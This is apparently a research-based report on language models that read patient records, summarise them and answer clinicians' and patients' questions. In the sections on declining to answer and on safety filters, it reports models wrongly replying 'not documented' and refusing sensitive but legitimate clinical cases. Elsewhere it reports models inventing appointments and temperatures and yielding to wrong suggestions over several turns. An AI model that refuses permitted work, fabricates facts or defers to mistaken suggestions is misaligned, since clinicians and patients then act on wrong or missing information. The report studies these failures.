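Studies disagree about whether a model does better with the whole record or with passages a search has picked out. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use different kinds of question.

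AlMannaa and colleagues built a strong retrieval system that searches by both wording and meaning, reranks the results and gives the model the best passages in date order. They compared this with giving the model the whole record, using 185 questions about patients with more than 8,000 tokens of notes. Retrieval gave the better answer on 48.1% of questions and the whole record on 42.2%. Retrieval did clearly better on questions about matters such as a patient's state at discharge, by 61.7% to 27.7%. The two tied on specific facts such as drugs and laboratory values. The whole record did better on questions about change over time, by 53.7% to 36.6%, but there were only 41 of these, so the difference was 22 questions to 15.

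A larger comparison also favours retrieval, but most of the gap comes from one model. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 MedLoCoMo questions to four small open models. Its best search method gave each model at most 7,000 tokens, made up of passages from the record and short facts that another model had extracted in advance. With this method, the models correctly answered an average of 63.1% of the answerable questions, against 44.8% with the whole record. One of the four, Mistral-7B, failed to give a valid answer to 821 of the 1,000 questions when it received the whole record, and each failure counted as an error. Without Mistral, the averages are 62% for retrieval and 57% for the whole record.

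Breaking down the results for the other three models by type of question shows where the remaining advantage comes from:

| Type of question | Whole record | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a care decision, one admission | 72% | 82% |
| Medical reasoning, one admission | 67% | 74% |
| How often something happened, several admissions | 43% | 47% |
| How a condition progressed, several admissions | 50% | 51% |
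| Comparison between admissions | 55% | 55% |

Retrieval helped most when one admission contained the answer, as expected, since search works best when there is one passage to find. It hardly helped when the model had to compare admissions or follow a disease over time. The whole-record scores may be a little low, because one of the three models had a context window of 32,000 tokens, too small for the longer timelines. All these models were also poor at recognising questions with no answer in the record. Averaged over the four, they recognised 14.8% of them with the whole record and 30.9% with the best search, far below GPT-5.1.

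When a chart is too long for a model's context window, the usual approach is to send only the most recent notes, which works badly for old facts. In Akinrele and colleagues' test, one Qwen model that read only recent admissions scored 83.8% when the evidence was near the end of the timeline, but 36.1% when it was more than 20 admissions back. The best search method scored 61.1% on that older evidence. Cahoon and colleagues found the same pattern at Stanford. When some of the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back, recall fell by 0.16 for models that filled their window with recent notes, but did not fall significantly for models that used search.

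Searching by meaning matched or beat recent notes on overall recall while using 69% fewer tokens. With Claude Opus 4.7, it would cut the cost of a question from about $1.92 to about $0.27. But questions that spanned several encounters were harder for every search method than for recent notes. Recall on those questions dropped by 0.13 for search by meaning, 0.14 for search by keyword and 0.20 for agentic search.

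The poor result for agentic search conflicts with the Chinese pregnancy test, where an agent had the best score. This may be because the Stanford agent could search only by keyword and the pregnancy records were much shorter. Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records*, found that agents gained too little to justify their cost on a harder task, comparing 10 to 50 artificial patient records at once. The questions were about groups, such as which patients had an unusual combination of symptoms, so a model couldn't answer them by looking at each patient separately.

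## Images, scanned pages and signals

The tests described so far gave models text, but a patient's file also holds X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and pictures of paper documents. A multimodal model can take in some of these directly. A vendor that says its tool covers "imaging" could mean that it reads the words in a scanned letter from another hospital, summarises a radiologist's written report, which requires no image, or interprets the scan itself by finding the tumour or the fluid. Interpreting the scan is the riskiest of these jobs because the reader has no text to check the model's statement against.

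### How a picture or a heart tracing reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, so a separate network, called an encoder, first has to turn an image into tokens. In Google's small open medical model, described in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and produces 256 tokens, or one for about every 3,100 pixels. These go into the prompt beside the words of the question.

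A CT scan is a stack of images called slices, often hundreds of them. MedGemma 1.5 takes at most 85, which come to 21,760 tokens. If the scan has more, the software picks 85 at equal spacing. For a scan of 340 slices, it would leave out three out of every four, and if each slice were 1 mm thick, a very small nodule could lie entirely within the omitted slices.

The software also has to compress the scan's brightness range. CT measures density on a scale of thousands of units, but the encoder distinguishes only 256 levels of each colour. Google's engineers therefore put three versions of each slice into the red, green and blue channels. One covers everything from air to bone, another soft tissue, and the third the narrow band where fresh bleeding in the brain shows up. MRI has no fixed scale, so it needs a different method.

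An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signals over time. For Med-Gemini, Saab and colleagues built an encoder that took the raw signal from all 12 channels and attached it to the smallest Gemini model. The language model's layers used the encoder's output as they produced each word, through a mechanism called cross-attention, rather than receiving it in the prompt. On a set of ECG questions with fixed answers, the model scored 57.7%, the best result at the time, compared with 51.6% for an earlier system that paired GPT-4 with a separate ECG network. Saab and colleagues presented the model as a proof of concept.

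### What hospital tools can read

Hospitals have started to convert scanned pages into text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. Salem Health in Oregon turned this on for Epic's chart search in April 2025. Until then, Epic could read only the label on a scanned document, according to *Epic offers more powerful and efficient ‘search’ capability* (Alley, 2025). A search for "penicillin" would have missed a scanned letter about a penicillin reaction if the label said "outside records". Alley also warned that indexing the older documents could take up to six months, and during that time an empty search result was weak evidence that the old scans did not contain the search term.

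Some AI tools now use scanned pages too. The commercial chart-review tool Evidently, which works with Epic, uses them in its summaries, according to the University of Iowa's *Evidently Cognitive AI for Health*. The University of Pennsylvania's Chart Hero searches them.

Software can misread the pages it is given. Sellergren and colleagues tested models on laboratory reports, some of them poorly lit or tilted scans. The models had to extract each test's name, result, unit, specimen, method and collection time. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. MedGemma 1.5 scored 91 on one collection of reports, 71 on another and 64 on a set of artificial reports in American layouts, although it had trained on other reports from all three. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 93, 90 and 81. An older MedGemma, several times the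 size of the new one, scored 76, 66 and 5. A hospital that receives reports from dozens of laboratories can't assume that a tool that reads one layout well will read the others well.

For X-rays and other scans, the tools mostly work from the radiologist's written report. Duke Health's *Meet Scout* lists notes, imaging reports and pathology reports among the material that Scout searches. Memorial Hermann (2026) announced in September that Epic's Art drafts messages to patients in Houston about laboratory and imaging results, replacing medical terms with plain language. OpenAI's setup guide for the Epic connection mentions neither images nor scanned pages. Before the launch, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers in 27 clinical uses, and OpenAI's examples also involve text: pre-visit reviews, timelines, medication reviews and handover summaries.

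None of these descriptions includes interpreting the scan itself. Chart Hero might be an exception, since Penn Medicine lists images among the sources it searches, and radiologists are among its testers. But testers most often use it to look up patient histories, prepare for new patients' visits and write general summaries. The developers added a one-click summary of the background that breast imaging specialists need for a second reading of an outside scan, but the radiologist still reads the scan.

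This may change. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* reported that Art's chart search would draw on "imaging" as well as notes, orders, medications and billing, but did not make clear whether that meant the images themselves or only the written reports. Images have also been hard to obtain because hospitals keep them in separate archives. According to AuntMinnie's *Epic adds one-click diagnostic image exchange*, Epic's exchange between hospitals carried only written reports and reference-quality images until August 2026, when it added full diagnostic-quality scans. Clinicians can now use it to open scans from other hospitals, and a future AI tool could in principle get them the same way. Law is another obstacle, since American regulators generally treat software that analyses an image or a heart tracing as a medical device.

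### A finding that depended on the question

The 2024 Med-Gemini work shows why a chat about a scan is harder to trust than one about a report. In a staged conversation with a primary care doctor, the model identified mild wear in the spine on a chest X-ray. It explained that the wear might not be the cause of the patient's history of back pain, suggested further investigations and wrote a plain-language version for the patient.

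Saab and colleagues then reported that the answer varied with the wording of the prompt. With some prompts the model left out the spinal changes, especially when the prompt pointed it to another part of the body. They did not measure how often this happened.

Mild wear in the spine is rarely urgent, but the same thing could happen with an urgent finding. A doctor who asks about the lungs may be relying on the software to mention a broken rib. Radiologists normally report what they find anywhere in the picture, whatever the referring doctor asked, but chat software does this only if its designers build it in. Sellergren and colleagues also found that changing the prompt still sometimes changed MedGemma 1.5's scores significantly.

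Google also tested whether Med-Gemini could write the whole report. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), experts compared its chest X-ray reports with those of the original radiologists in two image collections. They rated the AI report as equivalent or better for 57% and 96% of normal X-rays, but only 43% and 65% of abnormal ones. The wide gap between the two collections is a reason to distrust any single figure. For CT scans of the head and neck, experts judged 53% of the AI reports clinically acceptable.

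### Comparing scans over time

Doctors often want to know whether something has changed, such as whether the fluid around a lung is growing or shrinking. Sellergren and colleagues tested models on this with 1,326 examples, each a pair of chest X-rays from the same patient. The task was to decide whether a condition such as pneumonia had improved, stayed the same or worsened. MedGemma 1.5 scored 65.7%, up from 61.1% for the previous version. Gemini 3 Flash, a large general model, scored 67.3%, and a specialist model from 2023 scored highest, at 68.5%.

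They also tested the model on whole CT and MRI scans, asking whether a given condition was present, such as a bleed in the head, appendicitis or a torn knee cartilage. The prompt included the patient's history from the original report, so this was a small test of combining an image with the record. Half the cases for each condition were positive, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Input | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Guessing |
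|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries (text) | 80.4% | 93.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| Pairs of chest X-rays | 65.7% | 67.3% | 62.9% | 33% |
| CT scans | 61.1% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 50% |
| MRI scans | 64.7% | 60.3% | 55.5% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered 95% of questions about discharge summaries correctly but did little better than a coin toss on MRI. Its large advantage over MedGemma 1.5 in medical knowledge didn't help it with images. It scored 74.4% to MedGemma's 26.4% on MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions that includes images, but the two were level on CT. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 with Gemini 4, so the scores in the table are probably out of date. The limits on slices and brightness described earlier may also have lowered the models' scores, and a developer could loosen them.

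### Looking is a separate skill from reasoning

Newer models still have trouble with even very simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photo that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%).

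More reasoning hardly helped with vision questions. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at low and high reasoning effort, which sets how long a model works through a problem before it answers. A model got credit for a question only if it was right on all 16 tries, four at each of four versions. With more effort, the score of Carbon, one of the Gemini 4 models, rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This would make sense if the model misread the picture at the start, because it would then be reasoning from the wrong facts.

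The most worrying finding for patient records is that reading text in images was among the tasks where models were least accurate, although people found it among the easiest. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In a scanned medication list, one wrong digit can mean a tenfold overdose.

These numbers overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The images were of everyday things, and Gemini had generated most of them, so the test can't predict accuracy on a mammogram. Models also differ a lot. By the same strict standard, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. The choice of questions doesn't fully explain the weakness, though, because *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions chosen because people can answer them,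 also found consistent weaknesses in tasks ranging from reading text to following objects.

### When the picture and the report disagree

Radiologists make mistakes and leave things out. Suppose a report describes fluid on the left side of the chest, but the X-ray shows it on the right. A text-only tool will repeat the error and cite the sentence that contains it. A tool that receives both the report and the X-ray might catch the mistake, but it could also introduce one by misreading the image. The safest output would point out the conflict and leave the clinician to check the X-ray, just as a good summary would point out two conflicting medication lists.

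It is hard to test whether models do this, because the "right answers" for medical images often come from the reports. Sellergren and colleagues tested MedGemma 1.5 for the same five conditions on two sets of chest X-rays from one public collection. Its F1 was 89.5 on the first set and 41.5 on the second. For the first set, radiologists had reviewed the labels, and the researchers left out uncertain or unmentioned conditions. The second used the collection's original labels, which software had extracted from the reports, and counted uncertain or unmentioned conditions as absent. With those labels, a model would lose marks for correctly reporting a little fluid that the radiologist saw but didn't write down.

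Gemini 3 Pro also dropped, from 85.0 to 39.4. The labels can't explain the whole gap, because the sets contained different cases, and leaving out the unmentioned conditions also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. Still, the gap is about four times as large as the biggest difference between models on either set. The CT and MRI tests also counted a condition as absent if the report didn't mention it, so a score of 61% on CT partly measures agreement with what the radiologist wrote.

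A combined score can also mislead when a model receives both an X-ray and its report, because the model can answer nearly every question from the report, ignore the X-ray and still score highly. To find out what the X-ray contributes, testers have to give the model the X-ray alone, the report alone and both together. They should also include deliberate mismatches, such as a normal X-ray with a report of pneumonia, to see which source the model follows and whether it mentions the conflict.

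Each type of input needs retesting whenever the model changes. The newer of the two small versions of MedGemma was more accurate on MRI than the older one (64.7%, up from 51.3%), but it scored lower on Slake-VQA, an older set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI (59.8, down from 72.3). Sellergren and colleagues argue that Slake-VQA is a flawed test because it scores answers by matching words, but they also concede that the new version lost some performance as it took on more types of image.

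## Answering follow-up questions from clinicians and patients

A clinician who reads that an X-ray showed fluid around a lung will often want to ask what the team did about it. A chat window allows this, although about three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions stop after one question. Follow-up questions can also spread a mistake, because the system uses each answer when it writes the next one.

### What the model receives at each turn

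A language model doesn't remember earlier messages, so each time the clinician sends a question, the software builds a new input containing the standing instructions, the chosen part of the record, the earlier questions and answers, and the new question. In ChatEHR, the record seems to be part of the conversation, since the instructions that Shah and colleagues published refer the model to patient notes in "previous messages".

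Suppose a chart has 98,308 tokens, the Wisconsin median, and each question with its answer takes up 500. At the fourth question the model receives about 99,800 tokens, only 1.5% of them from the earlier conversation. The conversation can still have a large effect on the answer, because it is recent and usually deals with the same subject as the new question. The inputs for all four questions total about 396,000 tokens, so developers often store the processed record and reuse it to save money. If a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or shorten some of the text, and the clinician may not find out which parts.

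Before searching the chart, a retrieval tool has to use the earlier conversation to turn a follow-up like "Did it help?" into a full question, such as whether a particular drug reduced the patient's migraines. The original wording hardly resembles any passage in a chart. If the previous answer named the wrong drug, the search will look for the wrong drug too. Duke's Scout avoids this problem by treating every task as separate, but the clinician then has to write out each question in full.

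### How a mistake carries over

Consider the patient whose cardiologist stopped a blood thinner in February but whose surgeon pasted it into the March note. A clinician asks for the current medications, and the model wrongly includes the blood thinner because of that note. The clinician then asks how to prepare the patient for a tooth extraction, and the model explains when to pause and restart the drug. This advice may be good for someone who takes the blood thinner, but nothing in the second question prompts the model to check whether this patient does.

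The clinician can also introduce the mistake. If they ask "What dose of the blood thinner is he on?" when the patient doesn't take it, the system could answer with the dose in the April letter from the other hospital. A good answer would first correct the assumption.

There is evidence that errors carry over from one answer to the next, though most of it is indirect. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients' questions. Five models answered the questions from 238 conversations in order, with each model's own earlier answers kept in the input, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the physician's. Wrong answers roughly tripled between the first question and the third. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 to 59.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. After a wrong answer,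 the next was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to be wrong, depending on the model.

That link probably exists partly because some patients' problems are hard throughout, so a model would have got both questions wrong anyway. The conversations also involved no patient records, and newer models have replaced all five.

In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real records. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a series of connected questions about each of 967 patients in MIMIC-IV, using between one and five discharge summaries per patient. A series might start with the symptoms that led to an admission, go on to what the tests found, and end with whether the same symptoms led to the next admission. Twelve medical experts then reviewed every question. Across 24 models, errors compounded from one question to the next. Models that scored well on an existing test of single questions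 did not reliably do well on the series.

The test's design makes it easier for errors to compound. The questions were multiple choice, and where it made clinical sense, the researchers wanted wrong options that followed on from earlier wrong options. A model that had answered one question wrongly could therefore often find a later answer consistent with its mistake. But real charts carry the same risk, as the blood thinner example shows, because copied notes can contain plenty of text that agrees with an error.

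The closest evidence on leading questions comes from *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which spread the possible answers to medical test questions over several turns. After a model had picked the right answer or declined to answer, it was given wrong answers as suggestions. Compared with presenting all the options at once, this reduced accuracy and correct abstention by up to 30% on average across 17 models, and by as much as 65% for some. The effect in a clinic may be smaller, because a doctor's passing assumption puts less pressure on the model than a series of wrong suggestions, though a model has more reason to defer to a doctor who appears to know the patient.

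### An allergy outside the dates

A narrow date range can cause the same trouble without anyone making a mistake. In an invented example, a hospital treated a woman for a severe reaction to penicillin in 2016 and described it in her discharge letter. In December 2026 she comes in with a chest infection. The clinician selects notes and laboratory results from the past two years and asks the chat whether she has any allergies. None of the selected notes mentions one, so the model answers "No allergies documented".

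That answer fits the text the model received but is dangerously wrong for the patient. The clinician then asks which antibiotic would suit her. The input now contains two years of notes that mention no drug reaction and, just above the new question, a sentence stating that she has no documented allergies. The model suggests amoxicillin, a penicillin, and adds that no allergy rules it out.

Asking the model to double-check won't help, because the letter is still missing from the input. In ChatEHR, the clinician chooses the date range on an opening menu and must return to it to start a new session. Starting again with a wider range would include the letter and remove the false reassurance from the conversation.

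A safer first answer would be that no allergy appears in notes from December 2024 to December 2026, and that the search did not cover earlier notes or the allergy list. The software already has the clinician's selections, so it could print the dates and sources under every answer, even when the model fails to mention them. It could also send the model the allergy list whatever dates the clinician picks, as the Brussels assistant does, but this would not help if the reaction appears only in the letter.

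### ChatEHR's instructions

ChatEHR's instructions partly cover this case, since they tell the model to rely only on the notes and to say when an answer is missing or may fall outside the selected dates. The model may then offer related findings about the same patient. It should also keep the notes' medical terms and, when quoting, their original wording and abbreviations.

The hard part is recognising when the notes don't contain the answer. Notes from 2025 clearly can't answer a question about a potassium result from 2019. But "Does she have any allergies?" looks answerable even when the notes don't mention allergies, because the lack of any mention can be mistaken for a "no". The instruction to explain gaps may therefore fail on questions about whether something ever happened, which are the questions where a gap matters most.

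The ban on outside knowledge also has a drawback. Taken literally, it would stop the model from pointing out that amoxicillin is a penicillin, because a chart is unlikely to state this. The instructions also call for interpreting the patient's data, which requires some medical knowledge, so in practice how much is acceptable is left to the model.

Stanford chose this wording because it scored highest of the three versions on 50 patient-question pairs. The questions covered diagnostic reasoning, interpreting findings and planning treatment. One physician scored the answers, giving a full point if an answer was accurate and complete, half a point if it was incomplete or of limited use, and nothing if it was wrong or unhelpful.

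This was a reasonable way to choose between versions, but it is weak evidence that the winning version handles missing information well. The scale had no separate mark for correctly saying that information was missing, so such an answer could have earned anything from nothing to a full point. Only one physician scored the answers, so the test could not show how much the ranking depended on that physician's taste. Each version also gave only one answer per question, so the test did not cover follow-ups.

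### Tests of cited answers

The best-known public tests of answers that cite patient records are the ArchEHR-QA shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data. According to the organisers' call for the 2026 round, messages patients send through hospital portals are a major part of clinicians' workload. The aim is to draft replies from the patient's own notes and link each reply to its evidence.

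According to *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025), the original collection had 134 cases. Each has a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it, an excerpt from a hospital note and a clinician's answer. The sentences in the excerpt are numbered, and labels show which are relevant to the question.

In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had three medical students grade the answers that 28 systems gave to 100 of these cases. Of the 8,400 judgments on whether a reply answered the question, 45.5% were "yes", 31.4% were "partially" and 23.1% were "no". In 7.3% of judgments, the student found at least one statement that the notes contradicted.

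The three graders often disagreed, and were unanimous on whether a reply answered the question only 40.2% of the time. The share of answers judged to contradict the notes therefore depends on how the verdicts are combined. It is 3.6% by simple majority vote and 14.0% by a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable graders.

By 2026 the collection had grown to 167 cases (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026), and the organisers had split the work into four tasks. The best scores, out of 100, come from *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026).

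| Task | How the organisers scored it | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's question in 15 words or fewer | Similarity to a clinician's version | 31.2 |
| Find the sentences needed to answer it | F1 | 63.7 |
| Write an answer of 75 words or fewer | Mostly similarity to a clinician's answer | 36.3 |
| Match a clinician's answer to its supporting sentences | F1 | 81.5 |

The similarity scores are not percentages of correct answers, since a correct reply worded differently from the reference answer loses marks. The F1 scores are easier to interpret. The best system for finding evidence, from Majeedi and colleagues, ran GPT-4.1 five times on each case and kept the sentences that most runs chose. It missed about a third of the essential sentences. Of the sentences it selected, 60% were essential, 18% were useful background and 22% were irrelevant. Finding the evidence in a whole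 chart would be harder than in these short excerpts, although stronger models have since come out.

Models did better at matching sources to a finished answer than at finding evidence from the question alone. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used this difference by having their system draft several answers with citations, then label each sentence of the note according to whether the drafts needed it. The system came third at finding evidence, with a score of 62.9. A drawback for patient care is that it will treat a sentence about a serious bleed as irrelevant if none of the drafts mentioned the bleed.

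After every question about a patient, Kim and colleagues asked which sections of which discharge summaries supported the answer. The 24 models were worse at naming the source than at answering. They had to name the smallest sufficient set of sections, so a model got no credit if it added an unnecessary section, which a clinician would probably have forgiven, or if it missed half the evidence, which is a more serious failing.

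If the software answers "no allergies documented", it has no passage to cite unless a clinician once wrote that the patient had none, and that note may predate an allergic reaction. For negative answers like this, the useful evidence is a list of the documents the software searched.

### Declining to answer

A model can decline to answer too rarely or too often. The earlier tests on unanswerable questions measured the first problem, which was much worse in small open models than in GPT-5.1. Soni and Demner-Fushman reproduce a reply that shows the second. A family member asked whether the antibiotics given to an 88-year-old woman in hospital had been necessary. The note said that an X-ray showed pneumonia developing and that doctors started antibiotics right away. One system replied that "there is no information available regarding the necessity" of the drugs, and cited the heading "Discharge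 Instructions".

A system that wrongly answers "not documented" can do as much harm as one that invents a fact, because the clinician may stop looking. Tests should include both questions whose answers are in the record and questions whose answers aren't. They should report the error rates for each group separately, because a system that declined every question would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones.

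Safety filters can also block an answer. Arvan and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 through Microsoft's cloud service. Across 40 experiments, the models refused to answer on eight cases, all of which involved sensitive clinical content, and retrying did not reliably help. On another 11 cases, the service's content filter returned nothing, though retrying usually worked. Real charts often mention suicide attempts, abuse and drug use, so a hospital needs to check that its tool works on such charts.

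### Patients who question their own records

Shah and colleagues note that many patients paste their records into consumer chatbots. Other tools connect to the record or are built for health questions, including ChatGPT for Health, Claude for Health and LLMonFHIR, an open-source phone app that answers by voice or text in several languages. With all of these, no clinician checks the answer before the patient acts on it.

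Patients can catch some errors that a doctor would miss. The woman in the example probably remembers her reaction to penicillin, and would be surprised to read that she has no allergies. She is less likely to notice a misread scan report or a wrong account of why her doctors changed a drug. A patient who uploads a single discharge letter limits the chatbot to a very narrow date range, perhaps without realising it. Because a general chatbot can mix the letter's contents with general medical knowledge, the patient may be unable to tell which parts of an answer are about them.

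Answers are also often harder to read than they should be. Arvan and colleagues compared their system's answers with clinicians' on 20 cases, using the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate the American school grade needed to read a text. The clinicians' answers scored 10.7 and the model's 13.9, which is university level, although both used about the same number of words and sentences. A separate step to rewrite the answer lowered the model's score only to 12.5.

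Rewriting notes in plain language can nevertheless help patients a good deal. *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with discharge notes for heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Slides from DCRI (2025), Duke University's clinical research institute, show that the researchers asked GPT-4 for a detailed summary suited to a patient with low health literacy. Patients recruited through Duke's online portal each read two original notes and two rewritten ones.

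The simpler notes raised patients' scores by 1.2 points on a test of four multiple-choice questions (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.26), according to 2 Minute Medicine, a service that summarises medical studies. Patients also felt that they understood more and were more confident. Black and Hispanic patients, and those who reported knowing less about health, benefited most. But only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. The average gain for everyone who enrolled could be higher, since these groups overlap with those that gained most, or lower, if people left because they found even the simpler notes too hard.

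The study shows the benefit of a carefully prepared rewrite, because the researchers chose the notes and picked the prompts that gave the most readable and comprehensive results. A patient at home gets whatever the chatbot produces first. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether patients would notice that something was missing. *AI Patient Letters Improve Discharge Understanding* describes a second comparison, in which each participant read both a standard discharge letter and a GPT-4 version written for patients. It built on earlier work that found the GPT-4 letters clearer and better organised, but with some risk of omissions. If a letter leaves out a follow-up scan, for example, a patient who understands the letter may still not learn about the scan.

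Some of the information patients want may not be in the record. Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, interviewed ten patients in England about what a summary should contain. The patients wanted it to cover their daily routines, who supports them, recent losses or stresses, and how they prefer to receive care. Clinical notes concentrate on disease and billing, so a model that answers only from the notes will often have little information on these topics.

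Patients and doctors can also judge the same text differently. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on two consecutive daily notes for each of 50 children in a heart intensive care unit. The model had to summarise the changes in six to eight sentences at a grade 6 to 8 reading level, but its summaries averaged grade 10.6. Two parents and two children's heart specialists then rated each summary from 1 to 4, with the notes available.

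The parents' average ratings for helpfulness ranged from 3.25 to 3.36 across three questions. The doctors answered one question about how helpful the summary would be to a family, and their average rating was 2.97 (p = 0.007). They rated accuracy at 3.19, completeness at 3.04, and whether the summary could go out without revision at 2.96. The parents were reading about other people's children, which Han notes removed the emotional side of the task. Han also warns that a prompt asking for changes in a child's condition could lead a model to report one when the child was stable, although this did not happen with these very sick patients.

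Han attributes the gap to doctors underestimating what families gain from a plain account. The parents may also have been less able to spot errors and missing details, even with the notes to hand. Both could be true, and the ratings can't separate them. A better test would be to plant errors and omissions in some summaries and count how many the parents find.

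## What goes wrong in summaries and how often

Errors can enter a summary from the record, from the software that selects part of it, or from the model's own writing, and each source needs a different remedy. A stronger model won't help if it never receives the right note. A wider search can fix that, but it won't help when the model has the note and leaves out a fact.

### Notes that never reached the model

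A summary may draw on very little of a patient's record. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, Epic's summary tool for hospital inpatients, in a seven-hospital health system and posted the results on the medical preprint server medRxiv in 2026. The tool wrote 706 summaries covering 445 hospital stays and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, according to an article about the preprint, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

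For a patient with 200 notes, that would be about 12. The percentage alone doesn't show that important facts went missing, though Yesil Science accuses the tool of cherry-picking. Hospital stays produce many routine notes, and about half the words in a chart repeat earlier text, so a dozen well-chosen notes could cover most of what a doctor needs. To find out whether the tool left out anything important, someone would have to read the other 188 notes.

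An earlier Epic tool had a simpler problem, a limit on how much text it could process. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UC San Diego Health in August and September 2024, in which ten physicians tried the tool on recent patients' records. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle 8,192 tokens, including both the notes and the summary. The median emergency chart in Wisconsin is 12 times that long. One physician complained that the limit had left the tool with only two notes to summarise, and comments on 147 summaries mentioned technical limits of this kind 27 times.

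### Facts the model had and left out

Missing information was the most common criticism in San Diego, with 46 comments, compared with five about hallucinated or wrong information. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note that the tool had summarised. The true number of omissions was probably higher, since a missing fact is hard to notice.

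Another physician noticed that a summary had omitted a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, even though doctors had changed her medication for it. The physician wondered whether the model was biased against women's symptoms, but one case isn't enough to tell. Another explanation for some of the omissions is that the tool used the same prompt in every clinic, although emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a chart.

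Models leave things out even when the input is short. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, gave GPT-4 one emergency physician note, typically about 800 words long, from each of 100 visits and asked for a discharge summary. Emergency medicine residents found that 47% of the summaries left out something relevant, such as a concern that a patient had overdosed on Tylenol. Only 33% had no errors of any kind.

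GPT-3.5, the older model in the same test, omitted something in 50% of its summaries, so the better model barely reduced omissions. It reduced other errors much more, cutting the share of summaries with an inaccuracy from 36% to 10% and the share with a hallucination from 64% to 42%. Both models are long out of date, but the newest ones show a similar imbalance. In the Stanford test by Cahoon and colleagues, nearly everything the models included was true, but the best of them left out more than a fifth of the facts.

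Omissions also account for most of the dangerous errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes that a model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. They found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, rating an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In Williams and colleagues' study, an emergency physician judged that three of GPT-4's errors could cause permanent harm, and two of those were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated a stroke alert, and another left out the measured pressure inside a patient's eye.

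### Inventions and distortions

Invented details in summaries often seem to fill a slot where a fact would normally go. A discharge summary usually covers whom the patient should see next, and GPT-4 sometimes made this up when the original note didn't mention it. Williams and colleagues counted 11 cases of invented specialist follow-up, including one patient with nonexistent appointments in both rheumatology and neurology. Seven other summaries contained made-up advice about when to return to the emergency department.

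Another 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations filled gaps where the hospital had removed text to protect patients' privacy. In one of these, the most dangerous error in the study, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. A hospital's live records don't have such gaps, so the 42% figure overstates how often GPT-4 would have invented something in real use.

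Models can also invent numbers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes software for nurses in several hospitals in Taiwan. When organising patients' vital signs, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to confirm every note, but still judged the risk unacceptable. The software now shows vital signs straight from the record, and the model handles only prose such as radiology reports. This is a good solution wherever the record holds the number in its own field.

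Distortions misstate a fact that is in the record. In San Diego, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as "severe", but the summary called it moderate. Doctors often replace a severely narrowed valve but usually monitor a moderately narrowed one, so this error could delay an operation. In one of the emergency summaries, GPT-4 reported a negative result as positive on an eye-movement examination that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem.

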